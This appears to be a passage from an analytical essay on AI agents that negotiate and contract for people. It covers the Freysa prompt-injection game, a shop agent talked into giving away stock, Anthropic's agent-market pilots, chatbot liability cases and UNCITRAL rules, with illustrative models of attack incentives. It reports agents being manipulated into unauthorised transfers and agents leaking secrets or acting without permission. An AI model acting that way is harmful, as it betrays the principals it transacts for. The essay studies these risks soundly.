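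The winner misled the agent about what its payment function was for, and the agent treated an outgoing payment as an incoming one. He made the rule against transfers seem irrelevant rather than arguing that it was wrong, like the opponent Schelling describes who persuades a bargainer that his commitment doesn't cover the case at hand.

According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a third-party summary of the game's code, the first message cost $10, each message raised the fee by 0.78%, and the pool began at $3,000. Bitcoinist reports that 70% of each failed player's fee went into the prize and 30% to the developers. At those starting amounts, the first message was worth its fee to a player with at least a 1 in 300 chance of success. By the end, the prize was about 16 times larger but the fee was about 45 times larger, so a player needed a chance of about 1 in 105.

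The actual success rate was 1 in 482, or about 0.2%, which happens to match the breach rate in many of the earlier examples. At that rate, no message in the game was worth its fee. If 70% of every fee went into the pool, the players together paid about $63,000 for a prize of $47,000, though the fee schedule implies a total nearer $53,000. The developers' 30% would have come to about $19,000, well over the $3,000 they started the pool with, so they made money even though their agent failed.

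Some people presumably played for fun, and others may have thought themselves better than average. The winner may have been right, since the average is a poor guide to how a well-prepared message will do, and Willison notes that anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and source code. Confident buyers, whether or not they are right, may still pay a charge that ought to deter someone calculating the odds.

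Freysa also shows a weakness of limiting how many attempts each person gets. The players sent about two and a half messages each on average, so a limit of ten per person might have changed little. The agent lost after many people had tried, and a seller whose delegate talks to hundreds of strangers is in a similar position if those strangers can learn from one another.

PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists tested an AI shop agent and talked it into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

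### Agents that traded for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where agents, unlike Freysa, had legitimate trades to make, and made them with other agents. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office each got $100 to spend and told Claude, in an interview of under ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then haggled for a week on the office messaging system without consulting them. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

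Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Forty-four items sold in both mixed versions, once by an Opus agent and once by a Haiku agent, and the Opus agents got $3.64 more on average. In a broader comparison that also accounted for the buyer's model, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were each roughly 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for.

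The participants hardly noticed a difference between Opus and Haiku. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic reports no manipulation in the pilot, but says it didn't make the market especially adversarial. The traders were colleagues trading for small sums, so the result is weak evidence about deals between strangers with $10,000 at stake. Anthropic thinks agents working for companies might face very different incentives, and lists prompt injection among the risks.

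A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books for employees in six offices, then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. Anthropic attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

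There is even less field evidence on two delegates that attack each other. Freysa and the newsroom shop could only refuse, and the agents in Project Deal had little reason to attack. Even in the laboratory, Liu used a scripted counterpart, so the attacks went in only one direction. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect firms' agents to deal with each other increasingly often, and point to gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail. The contest model's predictions about spending and breakdown therefore rest on theory for now.

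### Does the deal bind the principal?

If a delegate signs at $40,000, whether the seller has to deliver the machine may depend on whether the buyer caused the mistake or the delegate made it on its own.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the customer did nothing to cause the mistake. The airline's chatbot told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling concerned a careless false statement, so it doesn't settle whether a contract signed by an AI agent is binding.

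In December 2023, a user got a California Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a large SUV for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. The dealership did not honour it. The user had steered the chatbot into the mistake and could hardly have thought the dealer meant the offer.

In July 2024 the UN's trade-law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that would treat these two situations differently, and later published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Attribution alone doesn't decide who is liable, but the guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output.

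Article 8, which countries may leave out, adds an exception. The other side can't rely on the system's action if two things are true:

- the user of the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

Suppose the seller's delegate misreads its price floor and accepts $45,000 from an honest buyer. The second condition fails, because $45,000 is an ordinary price and the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake. The seller has to deliver. This seems sensible, since the seller chose the delegate and could have tested it.

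A buyer who tricked the delegate into signing at $40,000 knew that the seller didn't expect it. The first condition is harder for the seller to meet. A seller whose own tests show that 2% of attacks succeed could have foreseen that one would eventually succeed, even if it could not have foreseen this particular contract. The wording leaves open whether that is enough to fail the condition. If it is, the robustness tests could become evidence against the seller.

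The guide says that Article 8 also covers interference by third parties. But if a stranger plants the text that misleads the delegate, a buyer who knows nothing about it can keep the deal. A dishonest buyer therefore has a reason to make his own attack look like a stranger's.

Releases and leaks would mostly fall outside the exception. If manipulation makes the delegate hand the decision back, the seller negotiates and signs for itself, so it has no unexpected automated action to disown. If the delegate reveals the seller's true limit and later signs at that figure, the contract is within the delegate's authority. Ordinary law on fraud or mistake may still help the seller, since Article 8 leaves other rules in place.

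The parties can also contract out of Article 8. A large buyer could insist on terms under which every deal an agent signs will stand, while a marketplace could write its own rules on when a deal is void. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May 2026. The institute adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Ordinary contract law already applies to AI models that transact for people, so Anthropic's account of Project Deal goes too far in saying that legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet". But much of what lawyers have written specifically for such agents is still a template.

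### How undoing deals changes the incentive to attack

The calculations from here on are illustrative, not published results. Suppose a court or marketplace undoes a manipulated deal with probability *v*, and the buyer then gets only the terms he could have had anyway. Breaking the delegate now gains him (1 − *v*)(*d* − *b*) on average. By the earlier attack threshold, he leaves the delegate alone as long as

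*d* ≤ *b* + *c* / (*p*(1 − *v*))

The table shows the largest demand in the $10,000 example that a buyer would not attack, if the delegate fails by capture.

| Chance that a manipulated deal is undone | $5 an attempt, 0.2% breach rate | $5 an attempt, 5% breach rate | 1 cent an attempt, 0.2% breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,500 | $100 | $5 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $200 | $10 |
| 75% | $10,000 | $400 | $20 |
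| 90% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $50 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $500 |

Protecting a $9,000 demand requires *v* to be about 72% in the first case, 99% in the second and 99.9% in the third. The law therefore adds useful protection when a delegate is already expensive to break, but it is a poor substitute for such a delegate.

The possibility of undoing the deal reduces the seller's average loss even when it doesn't deter the buyer. The seller's average share after a capture rises from *b* to *vd* + (1 − *v*)*b*. With a $9,000 demand and *v* at 50%, the seller gets $4,500 on average instead of nothing.

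The rule is weak against cheap attacks because a buyer who is caught loses nothing and just goes back to paying $49,000. If the court cancelled the sale instead, he would also lose the $1,000 he could have had by accepting. His average gain from a breach under capture would then be *d* − *v*, which is zero or less once *v* reaches *d*, so a 90% chance of cancellation would deter attacks on the $9,000 demand even if attempts were free. Like a monitor that breaks off the talks, cancellation stops working as the demand approaches the full $10,000.

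In practice, *v* may be low. The seller has to notice the manipulation, prove it, and recover the money or the machine. If it succeeds at these steps 50%, 80% and 90% of the time, respectively, *v* is 36%, and the largest safe demand in the table's first case rises from $2,500 to about $3,900.

Project Deal suggests that the hardest step in challenging a manipulated deal may be noticing the manipulation. In one case, the same seller's agent sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku, with no reported manipulation, so a low price alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Recovering money can also be difficult. The Freysa winner was entitled to the prize under the rules of the game, but he was known by a pseudonym, and a thief with the same anonymity would be hard to sue.

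The buyer can also lower *v* by taking a smaller discount. Suppose courts undo 90% of manipulated deals at $40,000, because the price is suspicious, but only 10% at $44,000. If the seller was demanding $9,000 more than $40,000, the buyer gains $900 on average by signing at $40,000 and $4,500 by signing at $44,000. A rule like Article 8 would probably catch the $1 car more easily than a slightly too generous discount.

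### When principals can disown honest deals

A rule that makes it easy to undo manipulated deals can also let a seller escape honest ones. Suppose a delegate sells the machine for $45,000, and the next day someone else offers $48,000. The seller could falsely claim that the first buyer manipulated the delegate. If the claim costs $500 to bring and would gain the seller $3,000, it is profitable on average when its chance of success is above one in six. A buyer deciding whether to attack the delegate makes the same kind of calculation.

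The court's errors matter even when sellers bring claims in good faith. Suppose buyers manipulate 100 of 1,000 deals, and the court undoes 80% of those and 5% of the other 900. It then undoes 80 manipulated deals and 45 honest ones, so 36% of the undone deals were honest. If the rule deters all manipulation, every deal the court undoes is honest.

This is worth it only if enough buyers would otherwise attack. If an honest sale falls through for good 5% of the time, the two sides lose $500 per deal on average. In the table's first case, a buyer who attacks wastes $2,500 on average before he succeeds. Counting only these two losses, a rule that deterred every attack would increase total gains if more than one buyer in five was willing to attack. If only one in ten was, the rule would lose twice as much as it saved.

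The second condition in Article 8 limits the disruption, because the seller must show that the buyer should have known. A rule that let principals disown any deal in which their own agent misbehaved would be far more disruptive. Across the 17 models Liu tested, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of the agent's duties, such as revealing a secret or acting without permission. The share ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst. Many of these breaches happened without any attack.

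Buyers would respond to such a rule by offering less or by asking a person at the seller's firm to confirm each deal. Confirmation would catch many manipulated contracts, but it would weaken the commitment, just as letting the delegate consult the seller would.

AI delegates do have one advantage over human agents in such disputes, because a seller can keep every message and rerun the negotiation. If the delegate signs at $40,000 in 30 of 100 reruns that include the suspicious message and in none of 100 that omit it, that is good evidence that the buyer caused the failure. If it signs about twice in 100 either way, the fault probably lies with the delegate. Liu's benchmark made comparisons of this kind. The test would need the exact model version that signed the contract, so a seller who wants to rely on the test must make sure that version stays available.
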